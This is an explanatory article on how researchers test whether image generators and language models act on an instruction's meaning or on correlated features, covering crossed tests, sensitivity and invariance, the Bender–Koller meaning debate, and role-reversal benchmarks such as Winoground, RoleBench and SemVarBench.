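# Testing whether a model acts on an instruction's meaning or on its correlates

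## What it means for a model to act on an instruction's meaning

A conditional model is a machine-learning model that produces an output from text meant to direct it. Examples include text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which turn a request into a reply. People mostly judge these systems by their outputs. If someone types "a bicycle leaning against a brick wall" and the picture shows that, the system seems to have followed the prompt.

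A correct picture doesn't show how the model arrived at it. If a user asks for a bicycle leaning against a wall, an image generator might draw the wall using only the word "bicycle", because people often lean bicycles against walls. The word would then be a correlate, a feature that usually accompanies an instruction's meaning in the training data without being that meaning. Other correlates can include a text's length, its topic, the scene that usually goes with it, or the form of the sentence. While the correlate and the meaning occur together, the picture looks the same whichever one the model uses. The difference becomes visible when the correlate is present but the meaning has changed, for instance when the user wants the bicycle at the bottom of a canal.

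Researchers have devised several kinds of test to tell whether a model acts on an instruction's meaning or on its correlates. These tests are needed because training does not check which one the model acts on.

### How training ties an output to a text

Most text-to-image generators have two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, about one list per word or piece of a word, and an image model uses those lists to generate the image. In many current systems, the text encoder is itself a language model. The one in *SeFi-Image* (2026) comes from Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images. SeFi-Image's developers chose a language model because such models cope well with long prompts, counting and spatial relations.

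The image model learns by removing noise. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the procedure, which in outline runs like this:

1. Take a captioned image from the training set and mix it with random noise: noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a = 1 leaves the image clean and a = 0 leaves only noise.
2. Give the image model the noisy image, the noise level and the encoded caption, and have it guess the noise.
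3. Measure the squared difference between the guess and the real noise, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to shrink it.

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. The image model learns to use text only because, when noise hides most of a picture, the caption narrows down what could be underneath and improves the model's guesses. Many systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence when generating a picture by making one guess with the prompt and one without it, and combining the two. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) summarises this method.

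In *Lens* (2026), a team at Microsoft collected about 800 million images and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a caption for each, averaging 109 words. They used an existing language model, GPT-OSS, as the text encoder and left it unchanged throughout. They trained only the image model, using a close variant of the noise-guessing exercise. In a further stage, the image model drew pictures for 8,406 prompts that had no images, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each picture against a list of criteria specific to its prompt. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output satisfies the instruction.

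Language models also learn in stages, starting with text prediction. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is close to zero when that probability was high and large when it was low. After this stage, the model continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good replies, applying the same penalty to the tokens of the reply.

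Usually there is another stage, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely. The scores often come from human judgements. In Aboulalaâ's account, this stage ideally makes a reply's new probability proportional to its old probability × exp(reward / β), where β sets how far the model may drift from where it began.

Each of these stages computes its penalty or reward from the output. If two rules inside a model would give the same outputs on all the training examples, they get the same score, even if they depend on different features of the prompt. Aboulalaâ remarks that no term in the text-prediction objective refers to the world. No term refers to what a prompt means either. Using a grader doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-4.1-mini can detect that the bicycle has a wall behind it but not whether the word "wall" caused the model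 to include it.

When the data fit two rules equally well, the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some rules rather than others, determine which one it learns. Better data can rule one out. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether its predictions fitted one coherent game, while a model trained on human championship games failed them. Random play reaches positions that good players avoid, and those positions rule out shortcuts that work well enough in sensible games.

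Long captions may do something similar for pictures. *Lens* compares three small image models trained on the same 130 million images with brief captions, detailed captions or an even mixture of the two. The detailed captions gave the best results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. A brief caption such as "a photo of a cat" leaves the model to fill in the rest of the picture with whatever is usual in its training images. Still, a higher GenEval score is weak evidence about which features a model uses, since many of the prompts ask for ordinary things.

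### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a company trains a small model to summarise and translate texts. In the training data, the instruction "summarise" always comes with a long article, and "translate" always comes with a short note. Two rules would fit this data. The verb rule is to summarise when the instruction contains "summarise" and translate when it contains "translate". The length rule is to summarise long texts and translate short ones, regardless of the instruction.

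| | Long article | Short note |
|---|---|---|
| **"Summarise"** | In training. Both rules give a summary. | Never in training. Verb rule: summary. Length rule: translation. |
| **"Translate"** | Never in training. Verb rule: translation. Length rule: summary. | In training. Both rules give a translation. |

Suppose each of the two cells that the training data fill has 500 examples. The verb rule and the length rule both get all 1,000 right. Testing on held-back examples, the usual precaution in machine learning, can't separate the rules, because those examples fall in the same two cells. In the other two cells, the verb rule gets every case right and the length rule gets every case wrong. A crossed test uses cases like these, where the meaning and a correlate that agree in training call for different outputs.

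Scores in between are harder to interpret. A model that gets 70% of the crossed cases right follows the verb more often than the length, but not reliably. A score of 50% could mean that the model follows length half the time, or that it uses a third feature nobody considered. A perfect score rules out length as the explanation, but it does not show that the model uses what "summarise" means, because a rule that matches the string of letters would score just as well.

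An early real case comes from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023. Those models are long outdated, but the design is still clean. They put 16 labelled examples into the prompt, rather than training the model on them, and asked for the label of a new one. In one set-up, every example labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every example labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The 1,200 test cases in each experiment reversed the pairing, with favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews.

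GPT-3 classified by sentiment in 92.4% of the crossed cases and by topic in 7.6%. When Si and colleagues added the instruction to classify by topic, it did so in 98.9%. Nothing in the 16 examples favoured sentiment, so the preference must have come from earlier training. The preference wasn't strictly a mistake, because a user might have wanted either classification, and which feature counts as the correlate depends on what the user wanted.

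Results on other tasks were less reassuring. In one, the label could stand for whether one sentence followed logically from another or for how far their words overlapped. The original GPT-3 model went by word overlap in 69.5% of the crossed cases, and a version with extra training on instructions did so in 39.2%. Explicit instructions had very uneven effects on this second model. Telling it to sort sentences by source, government documents against fiction, raised the share of cases it sorted that way from 28.7% to 70.7%. Telling it to sort by word overlap slightly lowered the share it sorted that way, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Si and colleagues tested only two models, four kinds of yes-or-no task and features they had picked by hand, so the percentages do not carry over to other systems. The results do show that a model told to use a feature may not use it.

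### Sensitivity and invariance

A crossed test compares the effect of an instruction's meaning with that of only one named correlate, so a general account of acting on meaning needs two broader requirements, sensitivity and invariance. Sensitivity means that the output changes in the right way when the instruction's meaning changes. Invariance means that the output still satisfies the instruction when only its wording changes.

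Let S(i) be the set of outputs that satisfy an instruction i. A model is sensitive to a change from i to another instruction j if its output for i lies in S(i) and its output for j lies in S(j). It is invariant under a rewording of i if its output for the reworded version still lies in S(i). The outputs need not be identical, since two different pictures of a lighthouse can both satisfy "a lighthouse" and "a picture of a lighthouse". A test of sensitivity should use instructions for which S(i) and S(j) do not overlap. Otherwise, a model could pass without changing its output. For example, one picture of a dog beside a cat satisfies both "a dog" and "a cat".

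Testing with pairs of inputs predates current models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList testing method, adapted the idea from software engineering. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a particular direction. Neither test requires a known correct answer for the original input, because both compare the model's answers with each other.

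Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone. A generator that returns the same photograph of a golden retriever for every prompt is perfectly invariant, and its picture will be correct for any rewording of "a golden retriever". A generator that returns a random image for every prompt would look responsive to anyone who only counted changes, so sensitivity requires the output to change in the right way. But even correct changes can come from a rule that only matches words. The verb rule from the office example always responds to "summarise" with a summary and to "translate" with a translation, but it fails when someone writes "give me the gist".

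A claim that a model meets both requirements is also indefinite unless it states which changes it covers. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) tested nine models that score how well a caption fits a photograph. These models don't generate images, but the logic of the test is the same. Lee took 40,000 photographs with human-written captions and made two kinds of new caption: rewordings that kept the meaning, and altered captions that swapped one object, colour or number for another. A smaller version of CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, scored the true caption above the altered one in 87% of cases overall. The figure was about 95% for swapped objects, 83% for colours and 66% for numbers, where guessing would give 50%. Calling this model "sensitive to meaning" without naming the kind of change would hide these differences.

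The choice of rewordings matters just as much. For EVA02-CLIP, one of the steadiest models in the comparison, simple additions such as "a photo of" shifted the score by 0.004 on average, while rewordings that changed the grammar or used synonyms shifted it by 0.009. Measuring the two requirements separately can also miss failures that appear when the two are tested together. When Lee reworded a caption and changed its meaning at the same time, the smaller CLIP model's success rate fell from 87% to 75%.

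In Lee's experiment, some models in Google's SigLIP family preferred the true caption only about 47% of the time, even when the altered caption named the wrong object. Lee attributes this to their training, which scores each caption separately instead of ranking captions against each other. But the same models are good at naming objects in photographs, which would be hard to do if they couldn't tell a dog from a bus. The way the experiment presented captions to them may account for part of the result.

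The changes a tester makes to a prompt determine which correlates the test can rule out. Replacing "dog" with "zebra" changes the words along with the meaning, so a model that responds only to which words are present will pass. To detect such a model, a tester needs a minimal pair, two prompts with different meanings and as little difference in wording as possible, such as "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat".

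### Understanding an instruction and being able to carry it out

A model can produce a wrong output without having acted on a correlate. It may have understood the instruction but been unable to carry it out, just as a person may know what "sing a high C" means but be unable to sing one. "Understanding" here means only that the instruction's meaning determined which task the model attempted, and implies nothing about inner experience.

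Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what someone shows on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply it to language models, whose answers can be made worse by the format of a prompt, the way a text splits into tokens, or limits on the output. An experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which they also report, illustrates the difference. GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely English sentence, and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. The task was the same in both conditions, so a failure to understand the instruction cannot explain the gap. Newer models trained to reason at length do much better on such tasks, although their accuracy still depends somewhat on how likely the answer is.

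In the GPT-3 experiments, the model did not sort sentences by word overlap when told to, but the score doesn't show why. The model may have misunderstood the instruction, had trouble judging overlap, or had too strong a tendency to sort by logical relation.

The kind of error often helps show whether a model misunderstood an instruction or lacked the ability to carry it out. If a model is asked to summarise a text, a bad summary suggests that it attempted the right task, while a fluent translation suggests that it attempted the wrong one. A tester can also check the ability separately by asking for the same output in a way that makes the instruction trivial to interpret. If an image model cannot draw a mouse chasing a cat even when it starts from a sketch of the scene, its failure on the written prompt is weak evidence about how it uses word order.

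Some cases are hard to sort this way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined a concept, such as the ABAB rhyme scheme, and then failed to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that were only façades, because the models failed in ways that no person who could give the definition would. On that reading, a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding, and a tester should not use it to excuse the failure as mere inability.

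Which system is being tested also matters. The *Lens* team put a separate language model in front of their image generator to rewrite vague requests as detailed prompts, and they call this standard practice in current systems. If such a product returns the right picture, that is evidence about the two models together, because the image model may have received a much easier text than the one the user typed.

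### Whether meaning is only a larger set of correlates

One objection is that the distinction between meaning and correlates is empty. Each test removes only one correlate, so a model that passes may be using a subtler one, and a model that passes many tests may be using a combination of them. On this view, there may be nothing more to meaning than such correlates. Some people conclude that models never act on meaning, and others that people, too, rely only on correlates.

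Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument for the sceptical conclusion. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, which is what a speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent from its form. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because one side of it is missing from the data.

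In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps the line. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still get by with a compliment, because exchanges of this sort usually ended with one. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help her, because it has never had any contact with sticks or bears.

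Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub, but given no inputs, outputs or compiler, and then asked to run a program. They argue that more code would not help, because no file contains the relation between programs and their results. However, they grant that real code includes tests that pair inputs with results, and that a learner equipped to recognise those tests would have partial access to what the programs mean.

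They had experimental evidence as well as thought experiments. BERT, a leading language model of the time, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao then added negated versions of the items, so that the words that had hinted at the correct answer appeared equally often with either answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. This was in effect a crossed test, and it showed that BERT had relied on a correlate rather than on meaning.

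In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that words get their meaning from contact with objects. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to one, yet both are meaningful. Similarly, a country might issue stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, or available only online. People would recognise all of these as stamps, even if they had never encountered such stamps before, because they know a stamp's role, which is that someone pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts.

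This bears directly on the objection about correlates, because a set of separate associations and a network of related concepts may give the same answers on familiar cases but behave differently when something changes. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, without having to learn this as a separate fact, whereas a set of associations would need a new entry.

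Both sides describe text as a projection of something richer, and their sharpest disagreement is over what text preserves. Bender and Koller see it as a projection of people's intents, and they think it hopeless to reconstruct those intents from form alone. Piantadosi and Hill answer with mathematical results showing that the shape of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be recovered from a single measurement followed over time. They take these results as grounds for thinking recovery possible, and as a warning against relying on intuition about what a learner can infer. They argue that finding out what a model has learned requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. They also concede that the octopus lacks something, such as knowledge of what a coconut looks like, and that contact with the world would enrich what a model knows.

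Later work has mostly refined these positions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that nobody could learn anything from meaningless marks, but argues that ordinary text isn't meaningless, because people produced it while dealing with the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to the word "meaning", arguing that representations learned from text alone lack meaning if it is reference, but may have it if it includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) identifies another camp, which considers experience necessary. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, language-technology researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

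Some evidence suggests that language models learn how words relate to one another within a structure, not just separate associations. In a study that van Duijn and colleagues summarise, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid, but it failed when they scrambled the directions at random. If it had relied on separate word associations, the rotated grid should have been as hard as the scrambled one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar agreement between language and vision models. Researchers can map the numbers that a language model assigns to words onto those that a vision model assigns to images, well enough to find the right visual concept from the word. Neither finding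 shows that a model uses this structure when it follows an instruction.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give another argument for scepticism. A sentence about a "bat" in a window may concern an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on the speaker's intention. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so what they write has no literal meaning. This conclusion bears less on instruction following than it may seem to, because the user supplies the intention behind an instruction, and the question is whether the output satisfies it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs.

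The definition by sensitivity and invariance does not depend on whether meaning is a matter of reference, conceptual role or intention. It does require agreement on which outputs satisfy which instructions, but people who disagree about meaning can usually agree that a text is a summary. Given that agreement and a stated set of changes, Bender and Piantadosi could check together whether a model passes. The definition also makes the objection about correlates more precise. A feature that fails to match the meaning in any case in the set cannot by itself explain success on the whole set. Whatever does explain that success must match the meaning in every case, and calling it meaning or a very good set of correlates makes little difference to predicting the model's behaviour on those cases.

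Whether a model has learned a network of concepts or a collection of shortcuts matters outside the test set, because shortcuts may fail on new cases where a network of concepts should still work. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary routes. When Vafa and colleagues forced unlikely but legal detours, the models' performance collapsed, and the street map reconstructed from their predictions contained many streets that could not exist. A test limited to ordinary routes would not have revealed these problems.

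## Image prompts with the same words in a different order

The prompts "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" form a minimal pair. The second is also a crossed test, because its words usually go with a cat chasing a mouse, but it describes the reverse. An image generator that ignores word order will probably draw a cat chasing a mouse for both prompts.

*Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) explains the difference by comparing a relation to a mathematical function. Chasing has two roles, the chaser and the chased, and a sentence fills them much as values fill a function's arguments. Chase(cat, mouse) and chase(mouse, cat) involve the same animals but describe different scenes. In English, word order usually determines which animal has which role, but other grammar can override it. For example, "a mouse being chased by a cat"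 names the mouse first but makes the cat the chaser.

The roles also have to be visible in the picture. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) point out that a mouse behind a cat isn't necessarily chasing it. The mouse also has to face the cat, look at it and lean into a run, so the generator may get the picture wrong only because it can't draw a chase.

### From choosing pictures to drawing them

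The test goes back to Winoground, a benchmark that Tristan Thrush and colleagues published in 2022. It has 400 pairs of captions, with the same words in a different order, and a picture for each caption. One pair is "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". Another describes a person in a helicopter that is in a car, and a person in a car that is in a helicopter. The models had to match the pictures to the captions, not generate images. A model that only checked for a bird and a snake could not tell which caption went with which picture.

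An image generator produces a picture, which a grader then has to judge. According to *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), only 171 of Winoground's 400 caption pairs suit this use, partly because the dataset's makers cared more about distinct meanings than about complete and unambiguous descriptions of a scene.

### Whether usual scenes crowd out their reversals

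An image generator may fail on "a mouse chasing a cat" because its training data contained so many cats chasing mice. Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested this idea in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data are public. They used a grammar parser on about 1.3 billion captions and counted subject-verb-object phrases such as dog-chase-ball. They then wrote 769 prompts, including reversed ones, and generated one picture for each. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and their ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Lovering and Pavlick then used a regression to estimate how the ratings varied with each count while holding the other counts fixed.

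Images were rated higher when the phrase was more common in the training captions. Among phrases whose reversal never occurred in the captions, the rating was 0.31 higher for every tenfold increase in frequency. The regression over all prompts also supported the idea that the more common a phrase was in training, the worse the model drew it with subject and object swapped.

When Lovering and Pavlick analysed the prompts in separate groups, a common reversal clearly lowered the rating only for prompts in their more usual direction, such as "a dog chasing a ball". For these prompts, each tenfold increase in the reversal's frequency went with a drop of 0.40. The drop was 0.11 for prompts in the less usual direction, such as "a ball chasing a dog", and 0.06 for phrases that never occurred in training. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant, which weakens the finding about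 reversals, because a common reversal would be expected to matter most for these prompts.

Lovering and Pavlick therefore report no strong evidence that the model draws "horse riding astronaut" badly because "astronaut riding horse" is common. They suggest that the lower ratings for reversed prompts may have affected the result, but the gap was small. Where both directions occurred in training, ratings averaged 0.46 for the less usual direction and 0.50 for the more usual one.

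Individual words also affected the ratings. A ball, for example, is usually the thing being chased. Among phrases that never occurred in training, ratings fell by 0.19 for every tenfold increase in how often the prompt's subject appeared as an object in other captions. A learned expectation, meaning an output that a model tends to produce because it was common in training, may therefore apply to balls in general and not just to dogs chasing balls. The counts are rough because the parser made mistakes. In a check of 100 captions where it had reported a phrase, it was wrong in 36.

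Malakouti and Kovashka found a clearer effect of direction with their test set, RoleBench. It covers ten actions, including chasing, riding, feeding and carrying, each in a usual and a reversed direction. They had five image models each generate 40 pictures per action and direction. An automatic grader, VQAScore, rated each picture's fit to the requested sentence and to its reversal. For reversed prompts, all five models' pictures fitted the usual scene better than the requested one. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 68.9 out of 100 for the requested scene and 84.9 for the usual one.

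If a model drew the same pictures for a usual prompt and its reversed version, the gap between the two sentences' ratings would keep its size and change its sign. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the requested sentence was 26.3 points ahead on usual prompts and 23.1 points behind on reversed ones, which is close to what a model would get if it ignored word order. For DALL-E 3, the requested sentence was 27.7 points ahead and 16.0 behind. Reversing the words changed DALL-E 3's pictures somewhat, but not enough for the requested sentence to rate higher. Part of the gap could come from the grader, if it rates sentences about familiar scenes higher.

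Malakouti and Kovashka observed that models could draw "a mouse chasing a boy", which is about as unusual as a mouse chasing a cat, so rarity alone does not explain the five models' trouble with the requested scenes. They propose that "a mouse chasing a cat" is harder because it competes with the very common image of a cat chasing a mouse, whereas pictures of boys chasing mice are not common enough to compete strongly. This hypothesis fits poorly with the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the frequency of the competing phrase had no clear effect on reversed prompts.

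They also trained SDXL on scenes such as "a mouse chasing a boy" and "a girl chasing a cat", which each cover half of the difficult prompt. On reversed prompts, the usual scene's lead over the requested one shrank from 23.1 points to 7.9. Nearly all of this change came from lower ratings for the usual scene, since the rating for the requested scene rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. Human judges saw more of an improvement, preferring the new pictures in 69% of comparisons and the original SDXL's in 22%.

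If unbalanced training data cause the problem, balanced data might fix it. Zhu and colleagues trained SDXL further on 80 pictures of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of a dog chasing a cat, then prompted it for chases between other pairs. It drew the cat and mouse correctly in only 3 of 30 pictures in each direction, and the bull and man in 4 of 30 in one direction and 5 of 30 in the other. They infer that the core problem is understanding the relation, not imbalance. But the model failed about as often on the usual direction, and many pictures showed no chase or left out one of the participants, so it may just have been bad at drawing chases. Also, 160 pictures can hardly offset the model's earlier training.

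### A third sentence with the same meaning

A pair of prompts can show that a model responds to word order, but the model may do so for the wrong reason. Suppose a generator always makes the first-named animal the chaser. It will draw both "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" correctly, and then fail on "a mouse being chased by a cat". To catch such rules, Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, SemVarBench, from sets of three sentences:

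- an anchor sentence, such as "a cat chasing a mouse"
- a reordering that changes the meaning, such as "a mouse chasing a cat"
- a reordering that keeps the meaning, such as "a mouse being chased by a cat"

Comparing the anchor with the sentence that changes the meaning tests sensitivity, and comparing it with the sentence that keeps the meaning tests invariance. The sentence that keeps the meaning may be worded slightly differently, because English rarely lets a writer reverse a sentence and keep its meaning without adding words like "being" and "by".

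Zhu and colleagues turned the 171 usable Winoground pairs into templates and had GPT-3.5 fill them in to make anchor sentences. To make the sentences with a changed meaning, they had it apply a fixed rule, such as swapping two nouns, because language models otherwise tend to write familiar combinations. Automatic filtering and checks by 15 annotators and three experts reduced the initial set of about 48,000 triples to 11,454.

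The conference version of the paper gives the size of the test set as both 648 and 684 triples. The correct number is almost certainly 684, which is the total in the table of categories after duplicates are removed and the number used to count the pictures in the description of the experiment. The paper also reports that 82.75% of the test triples belong to one category, 14.77% to two and 2.49% to three. Those shares correspond to whole numbers of triples (566, 101 and 17) if the set has 684 triples, but not if it has 648.

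Zhu and colleagues picked triples on which leading image models, including DALL-E 3, had scored badly, so the results are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of the benchmark.

### The two variation scores and κ

A grader gives each pair of a sentence and a picture a score, S, between 0 and 1, with up to 0.5 for the right objects and up to 0.5 for the right relation between them. Let A be the anchor sentence, C the sentence with the changed meaning and K the sentence with the kept meaning, and let a, c and k be the pictures a model draws for them. The usual measure of quality, average alignment, is the mean of S(A, a), S(C, c) and S(K, k).

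Zhu and colleagues add two variation scores and take the difference between them:

γ(changed) = |S(A, c) − S(A, a)| + |S(C, c) − S(C, a)|

γ(kept) = |S(A, k) − S(A, a)| + |S(K, k) − S(K, a)|

κ = γ(changed) − γ(kept)

The first formula measures how much pictures a and c differ in their fit to sentence A, and how much they differ in their fit to sentence C. Both differences are zero if the pictures show the same scene. The second formula does the same for pictures a and k. A good model should have a high γ(changed), a low γ(kept) and therefore a high κ.

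Suppose a picture with both animals scores 1 if the right one is chasing and 0.5 if the wrong one is. A model that draws all three sentences correctly has an average alignment of 1. Its γ(changed) is |0.5 − 1| + |1 − 0.5| = 1. Its pictures a and k both show the cat chasing, so γ(kept) is 0 and κ is 1.

A model that always draws the cat chasing scores 1, 0.5 and 1 on the three sentences, for an average alignment of 0.83. Its pictures never change, so both variation scores and κ are 0.

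A model that always makes the first-named animal the chaser swaps the roles whenever the animals are named in a different order, even when the reordered prompt is in the passive. Its scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, which again average 0.83. Its γ(changed) is 1, the same as the correct model's, but its γ(kept) is |0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 1| = 1, so its κ is 0.

The table adds two more cases, a model that always reverses the roles and a model that picks the chaser at random.

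| What the model draws | Average alignment | γ(changed) | γ(kept) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right chaser every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The cat chasing every time | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first-named animal chasing | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The wrong chaser every time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A chaser picked at random (expected values) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Average alignment is the same for a model that ignores word order and a model that follows it mechanically, but their variation scores differ. κ alone can't distinguish a perfect model from one that gets every direction wrong, because the formulas use absolute differences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a high κ while consistently drawing the wrong thing, so a reader needs both κ and average alignment.

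### What the image models scored

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 image models, with one picture per sentence. The graders were four language models that can read pictures: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. These are GPT-4o's scores for six of the image models. Because of rounding, κ can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns.

| Image model | Average alignment | γ(changed) | γ(kept) | κ |
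|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

DALL-E 3's average alignment is 0.82, but a generator that ignored word order completely could get 0.83 in the worked example. Ideogram 2 has almost the same alignment as DALL-E 3 and a higher κ. Its pictures changed more than DALL-E 3's when the meaning changed, and also slightly more when the meaning stayed the same. Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures changed about as much whether or not the meaning changed.

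Zhu and colleagues take the high values of γ(kept) as a sign that models respond to word order rather than to meaning. That may be partly right, but image generators start from random noise, so two pictures generated from the same sentence would also differ. With one picture per sentence, γ(kept) mixes this random variation with real effects of rewording. Subtracting γ(kept) to get κ removes much of the problem, because chance should affect both variation scores about equally.

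The graders are another reason not to take κ literally. In one triple, DALL-E 3 generated a picture for "The elder teacher's hand is on the young student's shoulder". GPT-4 Turbo scored the picture 0.95 for that sentence and 0.85 for the reverse, in which the student's hand is on the teacher's shoulder. If a grader takes off only 0.1 for reversed roles, even a perfect image model would score far below 1. The grading instructions may have contributed, since they listed "relevance" and "object accuracy" as criteria but did not mention relations.

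The size of κ also varied with the grader. Ideogram 2's κ was 0.20 with GPT-4o, 0.18 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.15 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three people scored 80 samples as a check, and their scores for CogView-3-Plus correlated only moderately with the graders' scores (up to 0.54). The ranking of models is more informative than the exact values, and a κ of 0.20 does not mean that a model got a fifth of the triples right.

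Models did far better with colour than with relations. A colour swap changes "a cat with black fur is chasing a red ball" to "a cat with red fur is chasing a black ball". With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, κ for colour was above 0.4 for many models, while most other categories were below 0.1. Ideogram 2 averaged 0.19 for attributes such as colour and material, 0.13 for comparisons such as "taller than", and 0.07 for relations.

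This difference makes sense if a model mostly links neighbouring words. "Red" is next to "ball" in the sentence, so a model can colour the ball correctly without working out how the objects relate to each other. Colours are also easy for a grader to check. With comparisons and relations, a model can more easily fall back on the usual scene. When DALL-E 3 was asked for a zebra taller than a giraffe, its image matched that prompt no better than its image of a giraffe taller than a zebra did, with both scoring 0.55.

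### Training a model to respect word order

Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve SDXL with further training. In some runs, they had it generate pictures from sentences in the training set, then trained it on the pictures that scored well and clearly fitted one sentence better than the other. In other runs, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better outputs over worse ones. With each method, they adjusted either the image model or the text encoder and reported results for four kinds of change (colour, absolute location, height and direction), giving 16 results to compare with the original model.

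For colour, training the image model on good pictures had the desired effect. Its γ(changed) rose from 0.33 to 0.38, its γ(kept) fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and κ rose from 0.08 to 0.18. This was unusual, as both variation scores rose in 11 of the 16 results, meaning the model became more sensitive to changes of meaning but less invariant under rewording. In nine, κ fell.

The clearest case was height, where γ(changed) rose from 0.34 to 0.40 after preference training of the text encoder, but γ(kept) rose from 0.23 to 0.53 and κ fell from 0.10 to −0.13. The model had become more likely to change its picture when the words were reordered, whether or not the meaning had changed. Testing only pairs whose meaning changed would have shown an improvement.

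Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training strengthens the link between each word and a region of the picture, but not the links between words. The number of examples may also matter, since they had about 4,400 candidate triples for colour and only about 200 for height.

### Where the test stands in 2026

The newest image models in these role-reversal tests date from 2024, and generators have improved a great deal since. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on the older GenEval benchmark have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. But a model can pass GenEval's position checks without distinguishing which of two animals is chasing the other. Neither the old κ scores nor the recent GenEval scores are a good guide to how often a current model draws "a mouse chasing a cat" correctly.

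The closest evidence from 2026 concerns whether word order still affects pictures in ways unrelated to meaning. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana, both of which now have newer versions. Some prompts named two things without saying where to put them, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". GPT-Image put the first-named one on the left in about 93% of the usable pictures, and Nano Banana did so in about 90%.

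This habit probably comes from the training data. In two large public collections of captioned images, Zhang and colleagues found that the thing named first in the caption was on the left in 89% and 87% of the cases they could check.

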